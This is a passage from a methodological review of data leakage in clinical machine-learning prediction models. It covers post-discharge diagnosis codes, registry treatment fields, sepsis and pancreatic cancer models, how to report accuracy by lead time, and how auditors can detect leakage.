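The clearest evidence comes from models that used data that did not yet exist at the prediction time. Most of these are yes/no models, which estimate whether a patient will die in hospital or be readmitted within 30 days, but not when. They make the same timing error as a survival model that is given the last creatinine value in a patient's file. The heart waiting-list model with a C-index of 0.94 is not a clear case, because its prediction time is unknown. The sepsis and pancreatic cancer models that used real signals from shortly before diagnosis are not clear cases either.

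### Diagnosis codes from after discharge

Hospitals label each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing. Staff choose the final codes after the patient has gone home or died, and many research databases store them without a timestamp. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these codes alone "predict" death in hospital.

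Ramadan and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019. About 2 per cent of the admissions ended in death. The researchers trained their models on the earliest 70 per cent of admissions and tested them on the latest 20 per cent, leaving out test patients who also appeared in the training data. The models received no vital signs, laboratory results or medications. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.976 (confidence interval 0.973 to 0.980), boosted trees 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. These scores were higher than those of published models that used many more kinds of input from the same database.

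The leading codes explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The largest odds ratio, 390, was for bleeding around the brain with deep coma, but its confidence interval ran from 29 to 5,284. The random forest relied most on the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders, which record that doctors already expected the patient to die. Even a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input for the boosted trees, perhaps because doctors record such minor injuries mainly when a patient has nothing worse.

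Testing on later admissions and on different patients did not expose the problem, because the test patients' codes also came from after discharge.

Ramadan and colleagues then searched for published studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, starting with those cited most often per year. They stopped at 100 prediction studies, of which 92 predicted an event during the same admission. Of these, 37 (40.2 per cent) used the admission's ICD codes as inputs, although both databases' documentation states that these codes are assigned after discharge.

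The 40.2 per cent measures how common the practice was among well-cited studies of one hospital's data, but not how much it raised each study's measured accuracy. A code for diabetes often records something the hospital knew on the first day, so a model that used only such codes may have gained little. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies of private hospital data are at least as badly affected, but say they have no evidence for this. They did not train a model without the leak, so the 0.976 shows how much the codes reveal about death but not how much they inflate the accuracy of a realistic model.

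The "present on admission" flag that accompanies each code can't reliably repair the data, because staff assign it after choosing the code, so it also depends on hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by when the hospital's computer stored each item. Codes from earlier admissions can also be legitimate to use if nobody revised them later.

### The same patients with and without the leak

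Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, made the missing comparison on the same database. Their software converts hospital records to a common format and stores both when each item happened and when it became available. For a blood test, these are the times when a nurse drew the blood and when the laboratory stored the result. In a sample of 100 MIMIC-IV patients, the time of availability was later than the time of the event for 71 per cent of timed events.

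Their experiment covered 131,007 patients, 4,185 of whom died in hospital or within a day of discharge. They trained one logistic regression on the information available at prediction time, and another with every diagnosis from the stay dated to admission, as happens when an analyst converts a diagnosis table that has no times. They tested both on 13,052 other patients, and tested the second again using only the information available at prediction time.

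| Hours after admission | Trained and tested on available data | Trained and tested on back-dated diagnoses | Trained on back-dated diagnoses, tested on available data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| 12 | 0.839 | 0.969 | 0.660 |
| 24 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.669 |
| 48 | 0.863 | 0.963 | 0.694 |

At six hours, back-dating appeared to raise the AUC by 0.136. But the model that scored 0.965 scored only 0.642 with the information a doctor would have had, a fall of 0.323 (interval 0.295 to 0.352). A hospital that picked this model for its higher score would have ended up with a much worse one. A leak in the training data alone lowered the AUC by only 0.01 in the invented waiting-list example, but by 0.188 here, presumably because the model had learned to rely on codes that were still missing at six hours.

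The difference is even larger in the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes the share of patients flagged by a model who die. The leaking model scored 0.654 on leaking data but 0.071 on available data. The model trained on available data scored 0.222, and a random ranking would score about 0.03.

A smaller timing error had a much smaller effect. Yang and colleagues trained a model as if every test result were available at the moment of the blood draw. When they tested it on data that was actually available, its AUC was within 0.012 of the correctly trained model's.

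The experiment itself uses future information, because it included only admissions that lasted at least 72 hours. A hospital can't know this six hours into a stay, and the rule excludes everyone who died or went home earlier. It affects all the models equally, so the comparison between them is still fair, but 0.829 is not quite the accuracy a hospital would see at six hours.

### Treatment fields in a cancer registry

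Registries also have fields that can leak future information. In *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, Çınar and Adalı (2026) used SEER, the US government's cancer registry programme, to predict death within a year of a lung adenocarcinoma diagnosis. They developed their models on 87,281 patients diagnosed from 2018 to 2021 and tested them on 22,012 diagnosed in 2022. Using only information available at diagnosis, the best model had an AUC of 0.840. Adding five fields that hospitals complete later raised it to 0.880: chemotherapy, radiotherapy, type of surgery, the reason for not operating and the time from diagnosis to first treatment.

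One possible entry for why a patient had no operation is that the patient died before it. All 116 patients with this entry in the development data died within the year. This is the most blatant leak in the file, but it can have had little effect on the AUC. These patients account for 0.4 per cent of the 30,822 deaths, so ranking them perfectly could add at most 0.004.

Blanks in the treatment-time field leak more information about the outcome. Of the patients with no recorded time to treatment, 73.0 per cent died within a year, compared with 26.8 per cent of the others. Since 35.3 per cent of all patients died, the field must have been blank for about 18 per cent of patients, including 38 per cent of those who died and 8 per cent of the survivors. A model using only whether the field was blank would have an AUC of about 0.65. Çınar and Adalı filled the blanks with the median time, which hides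 much of this signal. An analyst who treated "missing" as a separate category might have measured a larger inflation.

At a landmark three months after diagnosis, the treatment fields would be legitimate inputs.

### Length of stay

Total length of stay is another field that is known only after the stay ends. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) correct their own work after an audit found that the first version of their neural network had received the total length of the intensive care stay as an input. The network treats each stay as a graph that links the patient to their measurements. It uses the first 48 hours to predict whether patients still in intensive care will die in hospital.

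Without that input, the average AUC fell from 0.853 to 0.834, and in a simpler version of the network it fell from 0.840 to 0.820. Uddin and colleagues warn that the drop of about 0.02 does not isolate the effect of the input, because they changed the scaling of the patient's age and sex at the same time. They have replaced all their earlier results.

Their current network has an AUC of 0.878 to 0.900 on MIMIC-IV, higher than the version with the leak, because they also redesigned how it represents measurements. A reader who compared only the two published versions would conclude that removing the leak improved the model.

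The audit also found a larger distortion unrelated to timing. The first version was compared with a badly built logistic regression that had an AUC of 0.769, while a properly built one reached 0.870 to 0.888 on the new test sets. Gradient boosting, a standard method, now slightly outperforms the network on the Boston data.

Length of stay probably added so little because a short intensive care stay can mean either recovery or death. In the Faisalabad heart failure file, by contrast, a follow-up of less than 30 days nearly always meant death, so a model could learn much more from follow-up time.

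Models of urinary infections caused by catheters often include a similar field. The *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias for their choice of predictors, mainly because they used values that nobody could know at the time of prediction. Seven final models included the total time the catheter was in place. In one study, Liu Huiying (2025), this total was 21 days for patients who became infected and 7 days for the others.

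The total number of days a patient had a catheter can include days after the infection began. The number of days so far is a sensible input for a model that updates its forecast daily, because each extra day gives an infection another chance to develop.

### Events after the prediction time

Nazarov (2025), in *Temporal Validation and Data Leakage Auditing in Hospital Readmission Prediction*, reports the largest increase. His models predicted at discharge whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. He first gave them 25 inputs available by discharge, then added a readmission-risk flag and four kinds of event from the following week: laboratory tests within 72 hours, contact with a case manager, emergency visits and new antibiotics.

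| Model | AUC, discharge data only | AUC, later events added |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Neural network (TabTransformer) | 0.55 | 0.91 |

All 12,000 hospital stays were simulated, so the size of the increase depends on how strongly the simulation tied the later events to readmission, and it is weak evidence about real hospitals. The experiment does show that a leak can make predicted risks look more accurate, as well as improving the ranking. The logistic regression's predicted risks were off by 0.22 on average without the leak and by 0.08 with it, so checking the probabilities against outcomes in the same file would not have revealed the leak.

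Nazarov expects the leaking models to fall back to an AUC of 0.61 to 0.63 in use, but he did not test this. The experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests they would do worse than that, since their leaking model performed much worse than the one trained without the leak.

Some studies use inputs measured at the same time as the outcome. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* describes a neural network that identified which patients no longer had diabetes after weight-loss surgery, with an AUC of 0.889. Its inputs included patients' current blood sugar and diabetes drug use, which nearly define remission. When the researchers removed nine such variables, the AUC fell to 0.760, which is closer to the accuracy a surgeon could expect before operating.

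*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested whether better algorithms are less affected by this kind of leak. Ten models, from simple ones to large pretrained networks, all had an AUC of about 0.89 on survey data. Removing two markers that exist only after a diagnosis lowered each model's AUC by 0.049 to 0.051. With or without the markers, the models' AUCs were within 0.005 of one another, so removing the markers changed AUC about ten times as much as switching models did.

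### Why the increases cannot be averaged

An increase in AUC is hard to interpret without its starting point, because a model that starts at 0.63 has more room to improve than one that starts at 0.84. The last column below therefore gives the share of wrongly ordered patient pairs that the leak appeared to correct. Nazarov's gradient boosting model, for example, put 37 per cent of pairs in the wrong order without the leak and 6 per cent with it, so the leak appeared to correct 84 per cent of the errors.

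| Study | Inputs that came too late | AUC with them | AUC without | Increase | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazarov, simulated patients | events after discharge | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 84% |
| Yang and colleagues, at six hours | diagnoses from the whole stay | 0.965 | 0.829 | 0.136 | 80% |
| *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* | measurements taken with the outcome | 0.889 | 0.760 | 0.129 | 54% |
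| *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* | two markers of an earlier diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Çınar and Adalı | treatment fields | 0.880 | 0.840 | 0.040 | 25% |
| Uddin and colleagues | total length of stay | 0.853 | 0.834 | 0.019 | 11% |

Inputs inflate accuracy most when they record the outcome, or an event leading to it, for a large share of the patients who have the outcome. Diagnosis codes do this because nearly every patient who dies in hospital has some code for what went wrong. The registry entry for death before surgery is just as informative but applies to very few patients. Length of stay gives little information about the outcome, even though it is available for every patient.

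An average of the six increases would be meaningless because they are for different outcomes, one set of patients is simulated, and the increases are not all the same kind of quantity. In the experiment on back-dated diagnoses, the leaking model's test score was 0.136 higher than a properly trained model's and 0.323 higher than its own score in use. The other studies in the table report only the first kind of difference, so they probably understate how much a leaking model's accuracy would drop when a hospital started using it.

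Studies also differ in how many inputs they remove. In the diabetes study, removing weight regain alone lowered the AUC by 0.055, the most of any single variable, but removing all nine lowered it by 0.129. Patients who have regained weight also have a higher body mass index, so when one variable is removed, the others partly replace it. Testing suspicious inputs one at a time can therefore make the leakage from each look negligible.

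Removing too many variables can make leakage look larger than it is. *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* compares ovarian cancer models that used every numeric field in a file with models restricted to a panel of biomarkers. Most of the unrestricted models had AUCs of almost exactly 1, while the restricted models had AUCs of about 0.70. An AUC that close to 1 is a good reason to suspect a leak, but the restriction may also have removed legitimate predictors, so the gap of about 0.30 does not measure leakage.

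The published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to write about a leak that changed their results than about an audit that found nothing.

### How common leakage is

Leakage also affects fields outside medicine. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 papers in which researchers from 17 fields documented leakage in their own field, identifying 294 affected studies in total. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound because most of those researchers read only the text of the studies and did not check the code. The count also can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because the two looked for papers that reported errors.

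They distinguish eight types of leakage, and the cases above belong to the type in which a model uses inputs it should not have. Their example is a study that predicted high blood pressure from whether patients were taking drugs for it. They use "temporal leakage" for a different error, in which the test data are older than the training data. They also reanalyzed studies that predict civil wars. Every study they reviewed that reported a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression had a leak, and correcting the errors largely removed the advantage.

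Some other types of leakage can inflate accuracy considerably without any information from the future. In *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines, Data Leakage*, Ellis and Patel examined 607 diseases in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, using proteins measured in participants' blood. They report that leakage raised the mean AUC by 5 to 30 per cent. The only example of leakage they give is normalizing the data before splitting them into training and test sets, which lets the test patients influence the scale of the training data.

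It is unclear from the conference abstract whether the percentages are relative or absolute. If a model's AUC is 0.70, a 30 per cent increase would raise it to 0.91 if relative, or to a perfect 1.00 if absolute. For most of the diseases, adding proteins and similar blood measurements to age, sex and education changed the mean AUC by 0 to 10 per cent. A leak of the reported size could easily exceed the real benefit of those measurements.

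*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review of a single field, examined 169 studies published since 2021 that used artificial intelligence to detect or predict chronic kidney disease. Only 46 predicted a future outcome. In 122, the inputs and the diagnosis dated from about the same time, and one was ambiguous.

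Such models often use creatinine, which doctors also use to diagnose the disease, and this helps explain why some of them are almost 100 per cent accurate. That accuracy can be useful for automating a diagnosis, but it does not show that a model can give early warning of the disease. The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests, because 60 of them used the same public dataset of 400 patients.

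Suleiman and colleagues rated 164 of the 169 studies at high risk of bias in how they tested their models, and none at low risk. Small datasets and poor separation of training and test data were among the main reasons. They could firmly judge the risk of bias from predictors in only one study, which they rated high risk. The other 168 did not report clearly enough when the values were measured, whether they would have been available at prediction time or how the researchers had handled missing data, so readers cannot tell which of those models, if any, are free of look-ahead leakage.

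## Is a signal just before the event a warning or a leak?

Discharge codes leak because nobody had them when the prediction was due. Other inputs were recorded in time but resulted from an illness that had already begun or that a doctor already suspected. Suppose a patient loses weight in March, his doctor orders a scan in April and the registry records pancreatic cancer in May. A prediction made at the end of April can use both the weight loss and the scan order without look-ahead leakage. Researchers disagree about whether a model that relies on such inputs gives anyone a warning.

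### Disease, doctors' actions and the pace of testing

Some late signals come from the disease itself. Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, trained neural networks on the dated diagnosis codes of millions of Danes. In the six months before the cancer diagnosis, the most informative codes included jaundice, abdominal pain and weight loss. Earlier than that, type 2 diabetes contributed more.

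Other signals come from what clinicians do. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, measures lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) or starts antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that at least one of these steps came before the patient met the formal criteria in 84.8 per cent of hospital stays with sepsis.

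How often a patient is tested is also informative, whatever the results. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. These models had no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, but they performed nearly as well as published models that had the full record.

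The source of a signal does not determine how early it is. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) gives the example of fever, a sign of disease that can appear before the formal sepsis label but after the illness is clinically obvious. Removing doctors' orders from the inputs does not remove their judgement either, because a worried team also measures vital signs more often, as Yang, Jiao and colleagues point out.

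### Beyond the "no time machine" rule

Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that the usual advice, that a model must not use information from after the prediction time, is too simple. They call this advice the "no time machine rule". They define label leakage as any contamination of the inputs with information about the outcome, and they hold that it is sometimes appropriate. To decide whether it is, they consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions.

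On a plain reading of those terms, a blood culture order raises all three issues. A model that predicts every 15 minutes will soon have a culture order to use, but one that predicts only once, at admission, seldom will (cadence). The order adds new information to the hospital's computer, but it only records what the doctor who placed it already suspected (perspective). An alert can change the care of a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, but it is unlikely to change the care of one already on antibiotics (applicability).

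Yang, Jiao and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They reserve "leakage" for information that was unavailable at the prediction time, and ask separately whether the available information would exist at the stage of care where the model is supposed to help. Their article offers formal arguments and no new data. It separates four concerns:

| Concern | Example | Leakage? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
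| Information arrives after the prediction | discharge codes, unreported results | yes | freeze the record as it stood |
| Doctors' judgement enters the inputs | an unplanned lactate test | no | also test before the first sign of suspicion |
| Doctors' judgement shapes the outcome | an event dated by the first antibiotic | no | state how doctors confirm and date the event |
| Treatment changes the outcome | death after early antibiotics | no | state that the forecast assumes current care |

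A checklist of timestamps catches only the problem in the first row.

To test a model at a point before doctors suspect anything, researchers need to know when the suspicion began. The record doesn't contain that time, so they use a stand-in, such as a note, a test order, a treatment or a diagnosis code. Suppose a doctor orders a culture at 8:00, a model raises an alert at 9:00, and the patient receives antibiotics at 10:00 and meets the sepsis criteria at 14:00. The alert came five hours before the patient met the criteria and one hour before treatment, but one hour after the culture order. Yang, Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the stand-in in advance and repeating the analysis with others.

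The stronger claim that a model detected a change before the doctors did also requires evidence that the change could have been noticed at the time. One suggestion is to give reviewers the record only as it stood at a given hour, such as 06:00 on the third day after pancreatic surgery, and ask whether the patient was departing from the expected recovery. The reviewers must not know how the patient fared or what the model predicted.

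### Pancreatic cancer without the last few months

Placido and colleagues tested how much their model's accuracy depended on data from the months just before diagnosis. They used the Danish National Patient Registry, with 6.2 million patients and 23,985 cases of pancreatic cancer, and the records of 3 million US veterans, with about 3,900 cases. The model used each patient's codes up to an assessment date to predict cancer over periods of 3 to 60 months after that date. They set aside a tenth of the patients for the final test.

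Codes pile up before a diagnosis. In the Danish data, cases averaged 0.26 codes a month between 12 and 6 months before the diagnosis, 0.38 a month in the next three months and 1.33 a month in the last three. The researchers therefore trained further models without the codes from the last 3, 6 or 12 months before diagnosis:

| Codes removed before diagnosis | AUC, cancer within 36 months |
|---|---|
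| none | 0.879 |
| last 3 months | 0.843 |
| last 6 months | 0.829 |
| last 12 months | 0.827 |

These figures come from the body of the paper; the abstract gives 0.83 for the three-month exclusion. Most of the accuracy remained. Among the veterans the AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, perhaps because their codes piled up less before the event. The veteran cases had 2.6 times as many codes a month in the last three months before the event as they had 12 to 6 months before it, compared with 5 times as many in Denmark.

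The loss was much larger among the patients with the highest predicted risk, whom a screening programme would invite. Among the top 1,000 in a million, the Danish model with all codes found cancer within 36 months 104.7 times as often as random selection. Without the codes from the three months before diagnosis, it did so 47.6 times as often. For people over 50 and a 12-month horizon, removing those codes reduced the share of the top 1,000 who would develop cancer from 32 to 7 per cent. Placido and colleagues treat the remaining 70 patients as a conservative estimate of those whom doctors would not already have found.

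The paper describes the exclusion as a change to the training data. If the test histories kept their last months, the lower scores still benefit from late codes, and a test without those codes could be harder.

Exclusion windows are common in later studies, but the studies don't agree on their length. *How Deep is the Signal?* (2026), a study of colorectal cancer in London primary-care records, removed 12 months of data for every patient, except in the model's preliminary training, because earlier work had found the surge in codes up to 8 to 10 months before diagnosis. The right length seems to depend on the cancer. *TrajOnco* (2026) compared gaps of six months to five years. Its predictions for colorectal cancer were markedly better with a six-month gap than with a one-year gap, while those for liver cancer barely changed.

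Measuring a window back from the diagnosis also makes the prediction date depend on the outcome, as in the sepsis models that counted back from onset. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), the prediction date was 12 months before diagnosis for cases but 24 months before the last recorded condition for everyone else. Such a test can show that an early signal exists, but a clinic using the model would not get the same AUC.

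A longer window can also change which patients are included. *Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer Using Multimodal Learning on Electronic Health Records* (2025) required repeated laboratory tests before the window began, and had 535 cases with a six-month window and 372 with a 12-month one. A difference in accuracy between the two could therefore come from losing 163 patients.

In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (2025), Zheng, Khan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2023 study, trained a newer model on 19,426 cases among US veterans. Adding medication records significantly improved its performance, but some of that gain could come from drugs prescribed for early symptoms of the cancer itself.

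### A sepsis model before treatment begins

Kamran and colleagues applied a similar test to the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American hospital software company Epic. The model scored each inpatient every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics. They examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They assigned each stay its highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier in two steps. The last two columns use the hospital's own alert threshold.

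| Scores included | AUC | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| also before the first culture, lactate, antibiotic or fluid order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had begun, which is look-ahead leakage in the test. Whether the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 also reflects leakage is disputed, because every input behind the 0.62 was available when the model made its predictions. Kamran and colleagues conclude that the model did not help identify patients before their doctors had.

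An earlier cut-off also leaves less data, which explains part of that drop. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 orders on record when they met the criteria and 22 when treatment began. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's loss of 0.15 came from predicting earlier, and 0.06 from losing information about the doctors' actions. This division is rough because the comparison model differs in other ways too.

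The scoring may have lowered the last two AUCs further. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. If the highest score for patients without sepsis came from the whole stay, they had far more chances to reach a high one. If scores were pure noise, drawn afresh every 20 minutes, a patient with five hours of scores (15) would have a higher maximum than a patient with 86 hours (258) with probability 15/273, an AUC of 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the effect must be much smaller, but we cannot conclude from the AUC of 0.47 that the model ranked patients worse than chance over equal periods.

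Epic has since replaced the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. They also moved the cut-off earlier, to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, if one came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The lead times are medians among the sepsis patients the model flagged.

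| Health system | AUC before criteria | AUC before first order | Lead before criteria | Lead before first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 h | 7.1 h |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 h | 3.4 h |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 h | 1.4 h |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 h | 3.2 h |

The loss of 0.01 to 0.03 is far smaller than in the 2024 study, so the finding about the first version does not carry over to the second. It is less clear how far the second version is ahead of the doctors. Its alerts were live during the study, so if an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture, the model was credited with a lead, though the doctor might have suspected sepsis an hour later without it. Running the model silently would avoid this. The study also had to exclude 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each site, because the model gives no usable score in the first hour without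 a blood count.

The outcome also depends on doctors. Under that study's definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if his organs were failing and staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If doctors missed his infection, he counts as not having sepsis, so an alert from the model would not count as a correct prediction. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version's inputs still include medications and procedures.

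### The case for late signals, and against them

A test order in the record does not guarantee that anyone has recognised the disease. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, which tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor had asked for it. The researchers followed people with undiagnosed abnormal results through their later records. After a first abnormal result from a family practice, 81 per cent of those in the diabetes range had a diagnosis or treatment on record within a year, but only 37 per cent of those with poor kidney function and 38 per cent of those with anaemia. Some doctors may have decided that a borderline result did not warrant a recorded diagnosis, but a tool that draws attention to results already in the file could still help some of these patients.

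Late signals are also useful for decisions about patients already known to be ill. A heart transplant candidate is on short-term pump support only because doctors judged that the heart was failing, and that judgement is useful in the six-week US candidate risk score.

The same inputs can be worthless for early detection. A model that has learned to follow doctors' suspicions will predict a low risk when they suspect nothing, which is when a warning would matter most. Alerts about patients already under treatment add to those that staff learn to ignore.

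The date of a diagnosis can mislead in the same way as the inputs. Among UK Biobank participants whose records first showed diabetes within a year of enrolment, 48 per cent already had blood sugar in the diabetic range when they enrolled. For those first recorded two to five years later, it was 13 per cent. A model that predicts diagnoses of diabetes within a year is therefore in large part detecting existing diabetes, which is useful but needs a different evaluation. Jeong and colleagues found that models trained on recorded diagnoses, when used to choose whom to test, identified 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with abnormal values than models trained on the enrolment blood tests. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting low haemoglobin at enrolment.

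Whether a signal just before the event is a warning or a leak depends on the model's claimed use and prediction horizon. Weight loss two months before a cancer diagnosis is a good input for a tool that helps a family doctor choose whom to scan this week. But a high AUC that depends on this weight loss is not evidence that the model could find tumours a year earlier, when surgeons might still be able to remove them. The AUC is inflated only when it is used to support the claim of earlier detection.

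### Reporting accuracy by lead time

A single AUC for "death within a year" mixes patients who die next week with patients who die in eleven months. Imagine two models that each raise a false alarm for 10 per cent of the patients who survive the year. Of 100 patients who die, they flag these:

| Time from prediction to death | Deaths | Flagged by model A | Flagged by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 days | 30 | 27 | 11 |
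| 31–90 days | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| 91–180 days | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| 181–365 days | 30 | 3 | 11 |
| whole year | 100 | 36 | 36 |

Both models have a one-year AUC of 0.63. Model A is much better on a ward, where staff can act within days. But among the 70 patients who die after the first month, model A flags 9 (13 per cent), hardly more than its false alarm rate, while model B flags 25.

Reporting accuracy at several horizons does not separate a warning from a leak if every horizon starts at the time of prediction. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) presents accuracy for horizons of 10 to 730 days as performance by lead time, but the 730-day figure also counts patients diagnosed in the first week. Readers can easily mistake such a figure for accuracy two years before diagnosis. The review *Diagnostic Risk Prediction Models for Upper Gastrointestinal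 Cancers* describes the model of Placido and colleagues as reaching 0.71 "36 months prior to diagnosis". In the original paper, 0.71 is the Danish model's AUC among US veterans for cancer at any time within 36 months.

Placido and colleagues report one result by time to diagnosis. At a fixed threshold, their model trained on all codes caught 8 per cent of cancers about a year from diagnosis and 4 per cent of those about three years from it. These figures give a better idea of the model's value for early detection than the AUC of 0.879.

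Median lead time can also make a model look better than it is, because it covers only the patients the model flagged. A model that flags three patients in a hundred, each a year ahead, has a median lead time of a year. *Seeing Below the Limit of Detection* (2026), a study of blood tests for tumour DNA in breast cancer, instead reports the share of all patients with progressing disease whom a method flags at least 12 weeks before a scan shows it, with the false alarm rate held at 10 per cent. Missed patients lower that share.

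The share of correct alerts should also be reported with a time horizon. For single predictions by the second Epic model, 2 to 4 per cent of alerts were followed by sepsis within four hours, and 13 to 26 per cent at some point in the stay. The AUC fell from 0.75–0.86 at four hours to 0.72–0.83 for the whole stay. Quoting the four-hour AUC beside the whole-stay share of correct alerts would therefore make the model look better than it was at either horizon.

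In a survival model, a signal just before the event appears as an effect that changes over time. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* raises this issue for symptom codes that become much more frequent shortly before a diagnosis. A Cox model with a single coefficient for such a code averages a large effect in the first weeks after the prediction time with almost none later. Fitting one hazard ratio for the first 90 days and another for the rest of the horizon shows how long the signal lasts.

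## How can leakage be found in a finished model or a published study?

A high score does not prove a leak, and an ordinary score does not rule one out. The total length of stay that Uddin and colleagues had left in their inputs changed the AUC by only about 0.02. What settles the question is when each value became known. An auditor who has the registry's dated tables and the study's code can work through these steps:

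1. Write down the prediction time and the horizon.
2. For every input, note when somebody measured it and when it entered the database.
3. Rebuild each record as it stood at the prediction time and compare it with what the model received.
4. Check how well the length of the record, the number of updates and the time since the last entry predict the outcome on their own.
5. Score the model at several landmarks.
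6. Replace or remove the suspect inputs, retrain and compare.

### A date for every input

The prediction time has to be a rule that a doctor could apply on the day, such as "at listing" or "at every yearly visit". If neither the paper nor the code states such a rule, the auditor has to choose one to tell which values came after the prediction time.

Suppose a model predicts, 200 days after a kidney transplant, whether the patient will die within the following year. Part of the list might look like this:

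| Input | Days it describes | When the registry had it | Usable on day 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at transplant | day 0 | at listing | yes |
| Creatinine on the six-month form | about day 183 | up to 90 days after the form was due | only if the form had arrived |
| Last creatinine in the file | any | any | no, use the last value entered by day 200 |
| "Hospitalised since the last report" on the one-year form | 183 to 365 | after day 365 | no |
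| Dialysis start date, corrected from federal data | before the transplant | on the day of the correction | no, use the date the registry held at the time |
| Number of follow-up forms | all of follow-up | grows until death or the extraction date | no, count the forms in by day 200 |

Many files have no entry dates. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on the records of a cardiology ward in China, in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, they had to infer the timing of 345 out of 999 items. They made each of these available to the systems only on the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold information rather than leak it. They also repeated the analysis without the decision points that depended on inferred times, and the share of unacceptable decisions changed little (32.2 per cent against 30.3). In a transplant registry, the equivalent is to treat a form as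 unknown until its 90-day deadline has passed.

### Cutting the file and running the code again

An auditor deletes everything that reached the registry after the prediction time, runs the study's data preparation code on the rest, and compares the resulting table, cell by cell, with the model's input table. If a patient's creatinine is 1.2 in the model's table but 0.9 in the rebuilt one, the 1.2 came from a later test. The auditor also compares the lists of patients. Anyone who appears in the rebuilt table but not in the study was probably excluded because of something that happened later.

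Some differences are harmless. If the code fills gaps with an average or rescales a column, nearly every cell will change slightly. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared correct and leaking versions of the same analyses on 2,047 public datasets. Rescaling the data before splitting them left the average AUC unchanged to three decimals, and no preparation step of this kind raised it by more than about 0.001. Rescaling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the large inflation that Ellis and Patel reported in UK Biobank. But the bias grows with the number of columns per patient, and Roth's typical dataset had only 18.

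Cutting the data off at a given date does not remove entries that were added later and back-dated to before it, but these can be found with an old copy of the file. An auditor who can get one of SRTR's research files from 2022 can compare it with a 2022 record rebuilt from today's data.

Leakage is harder to find in free text. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used clinical notes to predict whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. They argue that filtering notes by date is not enough, because a note written before the cutoff may already mention the discharge plan, so they also masked words such as "discharge". Whether such a note is a leak depends on what the model is for.

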